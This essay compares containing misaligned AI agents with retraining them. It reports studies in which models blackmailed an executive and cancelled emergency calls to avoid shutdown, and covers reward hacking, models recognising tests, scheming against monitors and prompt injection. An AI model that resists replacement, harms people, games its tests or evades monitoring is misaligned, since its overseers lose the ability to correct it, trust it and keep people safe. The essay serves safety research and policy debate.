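# Containing misaligned AI agents or correcting the training behind their behaviour

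## Two remedies for an AI agent that misbehaves

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools, for example to run code or send email. Agents sometimes take harmful actions that nobody asked for. One response is to treat this misbehaviour as a hazard of using the agent and build safeguards around it. Another is to press the company that trained the model to train the tendency away. The experiments that made the problem widely known came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in June 2025.

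Anthropic's researchers gave a model the job of email agent at a fictional company, Summit Bridge, where it could read the staff's messages and send its own. The model could learn from the emails that the company was about to shut it down and replace it, and that an executive was having an extramarital affair. In some versions the researchers also gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests, that its replacement would not share. The model could accept its replacement or threaten to expose the affair.

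The leading models made the threat in most runs. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers tested 16 models, and 79% is the lowest rate only among the five in Anthropic's headline chart. *Agentic Misalignment*, by the programmer Simon Willison, reproduces that chart, which is based on 100 runs per model.

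In a harsher scenario, the executive was trapped in an overheating server room and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models charted cancelled it in more than half of their runs. Rates varied widely even among one company's models. Claude Sonnet 3.6 cancelled the call in 93% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that the scenario was contrived. They had removed the ethical options and forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas a real workplace usually offers other options, such as raising the matter with a colleague. They had also placed the affair and the shutdown notice close together, which may have prompted the models to use both. They knew of no case in which a deployed model had behaved this way. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent at work would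 do the same. They are also out of date, since *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test.

### Why "insider threats"

The study's subtitle described language models as possible "insider threats", a term from corporate and military security. An insider already has a pass, a login and some knowledge of where the valuable things are, so doesn't have to break in as an outsider would. The email agent at Summit Bridge had all of that. Anthropic called the behaviour agentic misalignment, meaning that an agent pursues an aim against its operators' wishes by harmful means, such as blackmail or sabotage. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from harmful compliance, where a model carries out a user's harmful request. Filtering users' requests does little to prevent agentic misalignment,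 because the user hasn't asked for anything wrong.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the testing organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, applies the US government's definition of insider risk to AI models. It reduces the definition to two elements. An insider has authorised access and does something that damages national security, knowingly or not. Because the definition does not require malice, agencies can apply the rules to a model without first settling whether it "means" anything by what it does. Drawing on the measures that agencies use on cleared staff, the memorandum recommends testing models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and restricting or revoking their access when something looks wrong.

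Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from such models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. That seems a fair description of the damage but a less useful guide to the remedy. An employer can screen people before hiring them, watch what they do and limit what they can reach, but cannot retrain an untrustworthy analyst's character. A model's developer can at least try to retrain the model, because it holds the numbers that determine the model's behaviour and can change them. A flaw in a model, unlike one in an employee, is also present in every copy at work, and a successful repair reaches all of them once the users update.

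A model's *disposition* is its tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, whether or not that situation has arisen. *Containment* leaves the disposition unchanged but limits the harm the model can do, through measures such as restricted access, isolation from other systems, monitoring and human approval for risky steps. *AI control* is the research programme that designs containment on the pessimistic assumption that the model may be working against its operators, so the safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them. *Correction* changes the disposition itself, through the model's training data, training tasks or rewards.

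### How training forms a disposition

Correction is possible only because a model's dispositions come from training, which developers carry out in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a standard account of these stages. In pre-training, the model practises predicting what comes next in billions or trillions of examples, which for a language model are mostly text. Each error leads to small adjustments in the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it. Over weeks or months, the model learns grammar, facts and how people tend to behave in various situations. Because some of the text is science fiction, it also learns how machines behave in stories.

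A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet much of an assistant. The developer next fine-tunes it on examples of the desired behaviour, such as good answers to difficult questions, and the model learns to produce more of the same. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. The reward may be based on human preferences between two answers or on an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward.

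Developers train a model by choosing examples and rewards, not by writing a rule such as "do not blackmail" into its code. They then have to test the model to find out what it has learned, which is sometimes not what they intended. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives two small examples from earlier research. In one, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. This is reward hacking, which means earning the training reward by cheating instead of doing the task. In the other, an agent had to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the course. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward was not at fault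 in that case. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing had forced the agent to learn one and not the other.

The coin example is more useful for thinking about agents at work. An agent can behave perfectly in every situation its developer thought to include and still have a disposition that shows only when the situation changes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical companion to Anthropic's announcement, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think a gap of this kind in training led to the blackmail. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools.

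### Who can apply which remedy

The *developer* of a model is the company that trains it and can change its weights. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the model to work, usually by renting access over the internet without holding the weights. For example, a bank that builds a customer-service agent on another company's model is a deployer. It can decide what the agent may see, which actions need human approval and when to switch it off. If the agent turns out to be misaligned, the bank can tighten those limits, complain to the developer or buy a different model.

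So containing a misbehaving agent falls mostly to the deployer, and correcting its training mostly to the developer. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They treat building trustworthy systems as one field of work and controlling systems already in use as another. They add that developers, deployers, cloud providers and the open-source community share responsibility for agents, and that none of them can make an agent trustworthy alone.

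The division between developers and deployers has exceptions on both sides. Developers use their own agents internally and have to contain them too. Some deployers download models with public weights, which they can retrain as they like; Bengio and colleagues put such models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Other deployers say they retrain. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads US Army Cyber Command, told a conference in October 2026 that people check the agents' work daily and that "if there's retraining to be done, then the retraining occurs". "Retraining" could mean anything from rewriting instructions to further fine-tuning on Army data. Teaching an agent to do a network analyst's job better is also different from finding out why a model resorts to blackmail under pressure and removing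 the cause. Finding and removing that cause probably requires access to the original training data and methods, which commercial developers rarely share.

### Weapons, cyber tools and military networks

The same disposition can cause anything from a nuisance to a disaster, depending on where the agent is deployed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three features of the setting that determine how bad a loss of control could get: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the model can reach, and what it has permission to do. The Summit Bridge agent, which had access only to an inbox, scored low on all three.

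Military agents are moving up on each count. Army Cyber Command set up a group called Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for a few cyber jobs, and has since mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Eubank said the command uses them to run, defend and attack networks. In *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) reports on documents that show the military trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. The Pentagon signed agreements in May with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Pistillo and colleagues also cite reports of AI systems that pick out and rank targets in live operations.

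For now, the Army relies on containment. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, describes a governance board that decides, task by task, whether an agent may work without a person checking. Eubank said that all work still has a human in the loop, but also that an agent can finish in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. Someone then has to check six months' worth of work quickly, which makes it tempting to check less of it.

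CNAS argues that misbehaviour may be more likely in war, as well as more harmful. Conflict keeps producing situations unlike anything the model was trained on, and an enemy will create more of them on purpose. Developers have mostly trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while military work calls for secrecy, deception and force, each only when authorised. CNAS concedes that there has been little research on whether military settings bring out bad behaviour, so this is still a prediction.

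Containment also has a drawback in military use that it lacks in an office. An agent barred from the command system is safer but less useful, and the pressure to grant it access grows as models improve. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means a model's tendency to do what people intend. A force that takes that view will want models it can trust with wider access, and only correcting their training can produce them. If the correction falls short, though, the force will have given wider access to a model it should not have trusted. The Army was making these plans after agents from leading laboratories had escaped human oversight and hacked other organisations.

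### Permanent, or not yet ruled out

People who favour containment often say that deployers will have to live with misbehaviour. This can mean that no training will ever remove the disposition to misbehave, or that nobody can yet show it is gone. The two claims are easy to confuse because both support keeping the safeguards on for now, but they otherwise have very different implications. If the disposition is permanent, pressing the developer for a fix is a waste of effort and the safeguards must stay for good. If it has merely not been ruled out, a fix is worth demanding, and better evidence could justify looser safeguards later.

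The 2025 experiments did not support the claim that the behaviour is permanent. Anthropic concluded only that "current safety training" did not reliably prevent it, which leaves open whether other training could. Sonnet 3.6 and Sonnet 3.7 came from the same developer and sat at opposite ends of the server-room chart before anyone had published the test. That difference and the later scores of zero on blackmail are evidence that the behaviour is not a fixed property of language models. An experiment that CNAS describes comes closer to showing permanence. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained hidden harmful behaviour into models, and it survived the safety training that followed. However, this shows only that one kind of disposition resisted the methods the researchers tried, not that untried methods would fail.

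The weaker claim is much better supported, and a perfect test score does not refute it. Suppose a model blackmails nobody in 100 runs, the number used to calculate each rate in 2025. Its true rate could still be 3%, since a model with that rate would get through 100 runs without blackmail about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). More runs without blackmail would lower the rate that could plausibly go undetected, but only for this scenario. They would provide little evidence about an agent on a military network whose orders conflict, or about a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues examined other simulated workplaces and found new failures in recent models from several developers. Anthropic writes that its auditing is "not yet sufficient to rule out" cases in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

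Eubank's plans for his agents fit the weaker claim. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports him saying that none of them "have strayed to this point" and asking how the command could "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". That is the right question to ask about a hazard that has not yet been ruled out, though it would be a strange one to ask about a permanent hazard. Months of good conduct inside tight limits can answer only part of it, because the agents have not yet faced the situations that the limits keep away from them.

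## The case for treating misbehaviour as a standing hazard

Most people who argue for containment claim that nobody can yet tell whether today's models are trustworthy, and that the people who use them have to decide what to do anyway. The fullest statement of this view is Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024). Redwood is a Californian nonprofit whose chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, is one of the main proponents of AI control. It advises developers to plan as if a powerful model might be scheming (hiding its aims and working to defeat the safety measures around it) and to make sure that such a model would fail. Government security agencies have since given similar advice, mostly by extending the rules of ordinary computer security.

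### What a clean test leaves open

A model with no harmful disposition will behave well in a test, but so may a model that has one and recognises the test. Repeating the test would not distinguish them, because the second model can recognise it each time.

Redwood Research calls this the basic problem with evaluating alignment. In 2024, the only way it knew of to rule out scheming with confidence was to show that a model was too weak to scheme. It judged GPT-4 to be that weak and proposed that developers treat more capable models as untrusted by default.

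In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. They add that results can shift with small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They say these problems can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

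A deployer deciding whether to prepare for the worst also has to weigh the harm that limits on an agent would prevent against the speed and convenience they would take away. Let *c* be the loss of speed and convenience, *L* the loss the limits would prevent if the agent misbehaved, and *p* the chance that it does. The limits are worth having when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If *L* is a thousand times *c*, any chance of misbehaviour above one in a thousand justifies them. The limits are probably worth having for an agent with wide powers over a military network, but may not be for one that books meeting rooms.

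Redwood also thought that a future breakthrough might let developers evaluate alignment with confidence, so its claim applies only to current tests.

### What the buyer of a model can change

Deployers can rarely retrain a model, even when they are sure it has a flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners direct their advice on training mainly to developers, who should reward security as well as performance, let agents learn the consequences of their actions in simulation, and look for inputs that bring out unexpected behaviour. They advise organisations that operate agents to give an agent the least access its task requires, isolate it from other systems, and require a person's approval before any action that would be costly or hard to reverse. They also advise these organisations to widen the agent's freedom in stages and narrow it again after a failure.

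An operator can do all of this without the developer's help, and some of it within minutes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, issued interim advice along these lines in August 2026. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that its demands include oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing, which means running an agent in a closed-off computing environment that restricts what it can communicate with. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the centre also wants operators to be able to "pull the plug" at once if something goes wrong, and to add safeguards to those already in the model where a failure would be intolerable.

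In the same article Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a software security company, compares deploying an agent to taking on "a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission". Checkmarx has a commercial interest in such controls, but the comparison is a good one, because an employer gives a new employee a restricted account without first assessing their character.

This argument depends on who is in a position to act. It would hold even if the developer could repair the model next month, because the deployer would still have to deal with the misbehaviour until then. The argument is therefore not evidence that the flaw is permanent.

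### The same limits for different causes

An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might switch off its security updates, because installing them requires a restart. Another agent, whose job is to install updates, might delete the firewall logs because a malicious insider slipped that request into a routine instruction. Both examples come from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. The first problem comes from a badly chosen goal and the second from a dishonest person, so training that corrected the first agent might do nothing for the second. Tighter permissions would help in both cases. For example, an agent without permission to delete logs can't delete them, whether the idea came from an insider, a quirk of training or something nobody has thought of.

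Redwood Research compares misaligned AI agents to compromised employees. A company that takes security seriously can't guarantee that every employee is loyal, so it limits the damage a few disloyal ones could do, which is easier to check than loyalty.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten practices that three American agencies published on 16 October 2026 for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The agencies define a control incident by the agent's significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning ones that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. Investigators need that distinction after an incident because it points to either the model or whoever gave the instruction as the source. It matters less for the preparations the agencies recommend, since minimal access and a quick way to stop the agent would limit the damage in either case.

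How well containment works depends much more on the kind of harm. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes a version of this argument in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). His main worry is that people will rely on AI work that looks fine but is wrong, particularly work on how to align much stronger systems, and this can happen without any deception. Shlegeris replied in the comments that control would also deal with some failures that involve no scheming. That is plausible for deleted logs but harder to see for bad analysis. If an agent's job is to write threat assessments, the safeguards will let a mistaken assessment through to the commander, and only someone who can judge the work will catch the mistake.

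### Agents are already at work

Organisations are already using agents, though nobody has shown how to align them reliably. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners report that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and Professional Security says deployment is proceeding quickly despite well-publicised incidents. If deployment continues whatever safety researchers do, withholding containment until models are trustworthy would leave people using the same models with fewer safeguards.

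Redwood's version of the argument is more hopeful. The first very capable models could speed up research on making later ones safe, and containment might let researchers use them for that before anyone can confirm that they are trustworthy.

Organisations deciding whether to contain an agent can also choose not to use it. In May 2026, the NCSC wrote that an agent whose actions an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment", in guidance summarised by Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The five countries' agencies went further and advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. One of those agencies, the US National Security Agency, belongs to the Pentagon, as does Army Cyber Command, which already uses agents to run, defend and attack networks. That work seems both risky and sensitive.

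The argument from timing is therefore stronger for some people than for others. A researcher at Redwood expects other organisations to deploy agents, so it makes sense to prepare for that. The argument is harder for a commander or a bank to make, because they decide whether to deploy their own agent.

### A stopgap or a permanent condition

Control researchers propose containment as a temporary measure. Redwood Research calls it "a fundamentally limited approach" because it relies on people and weaker, more trusted models to check what the strongest models do. As the gap in ability widens, checking becomes unreliable or too expensive, and developers will eventually need models that don't scheme. Redwood aims only to prevent a scheming model from causing a catastrophe before someone catches it. It expects that developers who caught one would be much more likely to stop and look for a real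 solution. Some critics fear that containment will instead hide the warning signs.

Shlegeris also tells another reader in the comments under Wentworth's essay that AI control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be". But Wentworth's objections did not persuade him that control should get less than about 20% of safety research. Wentworth thinks most of the danger lies with later, stronger systems, which control does not aim to handle, while Shlegeris thinks scheming by the first powerful models could do enough damage to deserve attention. Neither has persuaded the other, as Wentworth said eight months later.

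How long the limited period will last is uncertain. Redwood wrote in early 2024 about models that did not yet exist. National Law Review reports that by October 2026 the American agencies were advising organisations to assume, when building their controls, that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so a safeguard containing an ordinary human mistake may already be weak.

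Security authorities regard at least one weakness of language models, prompt injection, as lasting. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model will read, such as a line in a CV that directs the model to approve the candidate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains why this weakness may never go away.

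The title compares this attack with an older one on websites, in which someone types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent the older attack by marking which part of a query is a command and which part is data, because the database will never run the data. A language model has no such boundary. It takes in the operator's request and the candidate's CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to prioritise the operator's words, but that only adds a distinction between commands and data on top of a technology that, as David C puts it, "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

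He calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends designing systems on that basis. Ordinary software, which an attacker can't persuade, should limit what the model can do. An organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk should consider not using a language model for the job. He says there is "a good chance" that no full cure will come, but he doesn't rule one out.

Prompt injection is a different fault from agentic misalignment. Nobody had planted an instruction to blackmail in the Summit Bridge inbox. David C attributes the persistence of prompt injection to the missing boundary between instructions and data, which is no reason to expect agentic misalignment to persist. The agencies are closer to the control researchers on unexpected behaviour in general. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly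 "until" security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

Prompt injection may be the best reason to expect containment to remain necessary. Even if a developer removed every harmful disposition from a model, an outsider might be able to trick it, so an agent that reads outside material would still need limits on what it can reach. Those limits would also be in place if the developer turned out to be wrong about having removed the dispositions.

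### How much safety does containment add?

All of this assumes that the safeguards would hold. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, questions that assumption in *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* How much safety containment adds depends on how hard it would be for the model to defeat, so developers have to estimate the model's ability to defeat it. Leike doubts that they can do so with much confidence. Testers may overlook a strategy that the model would find, or fail to bring out the model's full ability, especially in work that is hard to score, such as subtly sabotaging research. If the estimate is too low, the safeguards may add very little safety.

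The objection is awkward for control researchers because it resembles their own case against trusting alignment tests. A model that fails to get past a safeguard during testing might still be able to do so. Redwood Research accepts much of this. If an evaluation estimated that a scheming model had less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, Redwood would put the real chance at "more like 5% to 20%". It still thinks safeguards are easier to evaluate than alignment, because developers need to find out only what a model can do, not what it would choose to do when nobody is looking. Leike allows that estimating a model's ability to get past safeguards might be easier than aligning it, but says that good enough predictions don't yet exist.

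The objection is probably weaker against some safeguards than others. A monitor has to recognise bad behaviour, so a cleverer model may deceive it. An agent with no connection to the payment system has to find or create one before it can move money, which is a different task from deceiving a monitor and often a harder one. But people configure those barriers, and the October guidance suggests how often they will leave a gap.

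Leike still supports using safeguards. He distinguishes between using them to make it acceptable to use models that are not aligned well enough to trust and using them as extra protection in case a model is less aligned than its developer believes. He finds the second reason compelling, and says that automated monitoring is cheap and has "basically no downside". That makes the extra protection worth having even though nobody knows how much it provides, but he would much prefer developers to build models that people can trust.

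Redwood's figures show why one of the two reasons can hold when the other doesn't. If a scheming model without safeguards would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, cutting that to 20% is a large gain for anyone who was going to use the model anyway. But a 20% risk is a disaster for an organisation that would have refused to use the model at that level and went ahead because a test put the risk below 1%.

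Leike concedes that other safeguards may make a model less useful, and a person who must approve each step costs far more than an automated monitor. But the cheaper measures may act too late. After the incidents of July 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that "relying on detection alone after the fact" would not be enough. A deployer can reasonably add cheap monitoring to work it would have given the agent anyway. But giving the agent access to a more sensitive network because it is monitored requires knowing how much protection the monitoring provides, and Leike says nobody has that number.

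## The case for correcting the training

Jan Leike ends *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* with the advice "Don't try to imprison a monster, build something that you can actually trust!" He says this partly because he doubts that anyone can measure how much safety containment adds, and partly because he thinks it is unclear how well control techniques will scale to models more capable than people. He calls alignment a "more holistic and sustainable" solution. A model with no harmful disposition would not try to defeat its safeguards, however capable it was.

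Leike also thought that containment added little value at the time, because "we aren't really facing much misalignment risk yet". That remark is now out of date. In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January 2026, he recalls that several models from early 2025 lied, cheated on tests or resorted to blackmail, and that he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it at Anthropic. His colleagues found a simple remedy. They added examples of good behaviour, new reinforcement learning tasks and artificial data for training the system that scores answers, and agentic misalignment in Anthropic's tests fell to about zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike could therefore support his 2026 argument for correction with a case in which it seemed to have worked.

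### Models that outgrow their safeguards

Alec, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, makes the argument about scaling in *I think alignment work is more promising than control work*. He measures a model's capability in made-up "intelligence points". Suppose a misaligned model needs 200 points to escape and take over despite the safeguards developers would use anyway, and basic control measures raise that to 225. Those measures prevent a takeover only by models between 200 and 225, because weaker models would have failed anyway and stronger ones still succeed. To extend that range, researchers have to design safeguards against more capable models, so each further gain is harder to get.

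Alignment researchers struggle with data and training algorithms rather than with an AI that looks for mistakes to exploit. Alec therefore expects alignment to get harder more slowly than control. By the essay's rough count, 180 of 750 full-time safety researchers at established organisations work on alignment and 40 on control, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. Alec would prefer 8 to 1. One reply suggests 3 or 4 to 1, partly because AI companies already have commercial reasons to work on alignment, so outsiders add less there.

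Another reply is that safeguards are also useful below 200 points, since a model too weak to take over could still sabotage the research meant to make its successors safe. The contrast between a clever opponent and passive data is also less clear than it seems, because training can reward behaviour that only looks good, as it did with the robotic arm that appeared to grasp an object. Paul Christiano (2026), who helped invent the standard method of training models on human preferences, argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, people correcting a model also face pressure that works against them, and for that reason one of Alec's readers would rather face the model than the training process.

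There is better evidence that one kind of containment is already weakening. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), warns that this monitoring is becoming less effective. Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte* reports his reasons: models now interact with people, tools and other AI systems, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they are gaining abilities that don't depend on putting their reasoning into words. These changes would not directly weaken a limit on what an agent can reach.

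Correcting the training also becomes harder as models grow more capable. Leike says in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. They need to do so to write training data, review records of a model's behaviour and judge whether a change has helped. Once models do things that people can't follow, he expects the work to feel like trying to raise a score on a test that nobody can see or fully trust. His colleague Evan Hubinger takes a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, where he describes most current models as "pretty well aligned". The computer scientist Boaz Barak adds in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes. The scaling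 argument is therefore a reason not to rely on containment permanently, but it doesn't show that today's training methods would work better for much stronger models.

Alec also speculates that containment could create the disposition it guards against. If developers treat their models as untrusted adversaries and people write about it, the next generation of models could learn from those texts that an AI assistant is a character nobody trusts, and play the villain when they get the chance. Alec does not find this convincing enough to give up on control. One critic, also speculating, replies that a model so easily swayed would be too fragile to be very useful, and that training will mostly have determined such behaviour directly.

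### One repair for every deployer

A bank and an army that use the same model get the same dispositions, but each has to build its own safeguards. Suppose 100 organisations use the model and each has a 5% chance of leaving a serious gap. On average, five will have a gap, and if the gaps arise independently, the chance that none does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A successful correction by the developer protects all 100, including those with no security staff. To get the changes that Leike describes, a customer only had to switch to Sonnet 4.5 or a later model.

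The drawback is that a failed correction also affects everyone. If the developer has a 5% chance of wrongly believing that it has removed the disposition, the average number of exposed organisations is still five, but there is now a 5% chance that all 100 are exposed at once. A single company might not care about the difference, but a government probably should, since it has to worry about banks, power stations and military units failing together.

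A developer's correction also affects only the users of its own models, and only while nobody undoes it. Leike notes in *Alignment is not solved* that it is easy to steer a model towards good behaviour, but that making an equally capable "evil version of Claude" would also be "pretty easy". Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, but users of a model with public weights could undo its developer's correction.

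Not every safeguard has to be built 100 times. Leike points out in *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* that many companies that sell access to language models already run automated classifiers over their customers' traffic. These mostly look for misuse by users, but a developer could check the same traffic for misbehaviour by the model. The argument from scale is therefore stronger against leaving containment to each deployer than against safeguards that the developer runs for everyone.

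### Harm within an agent's authority

An agent that needs permission for every action is close to being an adviser. One reader remarks in the discussion of *The Case Against AI Control Research* that people want their work done for them, not just advice on how to do it. To do that work, an agent needs authority to act, and some harmful acts fall within that authority.

In the blackmail at Summit Bridge, for example, the agent's job was to read and send email, and the threat was an email. Access limits could have kept the agent away from the payroll or the door locks, but the company couldn't have stopped it from writing to colleagues and still had it do its job. Someone could have approved every message, but that would have used up much of the time the agent was there to save. An agent that defends a military network has a similar problem. It may need the power to disconnect a computer within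 seconds, and the same command that stops an intruder could cut off a unit in the middle of an operation. Whether the command is harmful depends on the circumstances and on why the agent gives it, which a list of permissions doesn't capture.

Leike mentions one way round this, which is to use an untrusted model only where people can reliably evaluate its output. That would exclude a lot of the work organisations want agents to do. Alec is partly persuaded that limits on permissions will hold up better than monitoring as models improve.

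Correcting the training would have to give the agent something like good judgement. According to Key4biz, Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which means doing what someone asks, from value alignment, which means keeping to general principles in new, ambiguous or hostile situations. An agent with broad authority needs value alignment, because nobody can write instructions for every case. In a commentary on *An Alien Mind*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Pachocki's view as that value alignment matters most and that the fundamental difficulty is getting values to generalise.

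There is some reason to think that training can do this. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, when Anthropic trains Claude on a written "constitution", it relies on what the model learned about human motives in pre-training. A principle such as "be harmless" can guide a model only if the model already partly understands what harm is. That understanding doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid causing harm under pressure, since people who commit blackmail also understand what harm is.

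The argument from authority is weaker when a deployer can divide that authority. A company can let an employee make small payments alone but require a second signature for large ones, and it can do the same with an agent. The difficulty remains when speed matters or when an otherwise ordinary action has harmful content.

### Causes and patches

Lists of AI dangers tend to consist of outcomes, such as cyberattacks or systems that escape human control. Someone who starts from such a list will naturally look for a way to block each outcome. That can work, but it doesn't show which dangers share a cause, or whether a failure began in the model or in the way people connected it to other systems.

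If Summit Bridge had installed a filter that caught the threatening email, the company would have stopped that email without learning why the model wrote it. The model might have been reacting to its replacement, to a conflict between its goal and the company's, or to a situation that resembled the plot of a thriller. Each cause would lead to different problems elsewhere. For example, a model that resists replacement might sabotage its successor, which a filter for threats would not prevent. Military safety engineers follow a similar rule for equipment, which is to remove a hazard from the design before adding guards against it.

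Looking for the causes of a model's behaviour has sometimes helped. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's researchers found a set of training data that was making the model much more likely to recognise tests. They removed it, and Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that the finished model was much less aware of being tested and much less misaligned. A safeguard around the finished model would not have revealed that dataset.

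But retraining can also be a patch. A developer who trains a model on blackmail scenarios until the blackmail stops may understand the cause no better than the company with the filter. Penalising cheating may be the same kind of patch, since Christiano worries that the model may keep aiming for a high score and only change how it gets one. He thinks none of the available fixes is reliable yet. The argument therefore supports investigating causes, and it supports retraining only when that is based on what the investigation found.

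### Wentworth's case against control research

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), John Wentworth argues that safeguards address a small part of the danger, even if they work.

Wentworth distinguishes *early transformative AI*, which is roughly as capable as people and can speed up research dramatically, from superintelligence, which comes later and is far more capable. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone first solves some hard technical problems, which he says nobody currently knows how to do. Control researchers hope that early transformative AI will help to solve them, and they want to make sure it doesn't scheme against the people in charge by escaping or sabotaging the work. Wentworth replies that an early AI can give a wrong answer about superintelligence without ever scheming, and that such an error is what would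 kill people.

He thinks the most likely disaster begins when a laboratory asks its early AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces what he calls "slop", which is work that looks right at first but isn't. The laboratory can't safely test the proposal on a real superintelligence, and its staff have only worked with weaker systems, so they go ahead with it. In one variant, the AI flatters the researchers by arguing that their favourite ideas will work. In another, they ask it to criticise its own proposal, and it gives a convincing argument with a fatal loophole. In a third, someone examines the AI and correctly concludes that it isn't scheming, but the proposal is still wrong.

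One reader asked why an AI that could make verifiable breakthroughs in physics or biology would produce slop about alignment. Wentworth answered that training rewards whatever evaluators rate highly. When work is hard to check, evaluators have predictable biases, and outputs that appeal to those biases can score better than good ones.

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies have effectively admitted they will have to hand safety work over to AI once it can improve itself. Leike favours this idea. He wants to build a model that people can trust and that matches them at alignment research, then let it work out how to align superintelligence. He also reports, in *Alignment is not solved*, that his team spent a good part of 2025 on ways to supervise hard tasks with no clear right answer and made little progress, which fits Wentworth's worry. Leike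 answers that experts will still be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher, and can have models replicate the most interesting results many times. A commenter under his essay objects that closely related models may share the same errors, so their agreement would be a poor check.

Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI schemes successfully. One of his readers compared the two stages using made-up numbers, with a 10% risk of catastrophe in the first and a 99% risk in the second. Humanity's chance of surviving both would then be 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. If a billion dollars for control cut the first risk to 5%, that chance would rise to 0.95%. If the same money went to alignment instead and cut the second risk to 98%, the chance would rise to 1.8%, a gain 18 times as large. The reader concluded that both were worth billions, which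 was not Wentworth's argument. The size of the gap depends on the pessimistic assumption of a 99% risk in the second stage. If both stages carried a 10% risk and the money halved either one, control and alignment would be equally valuable.

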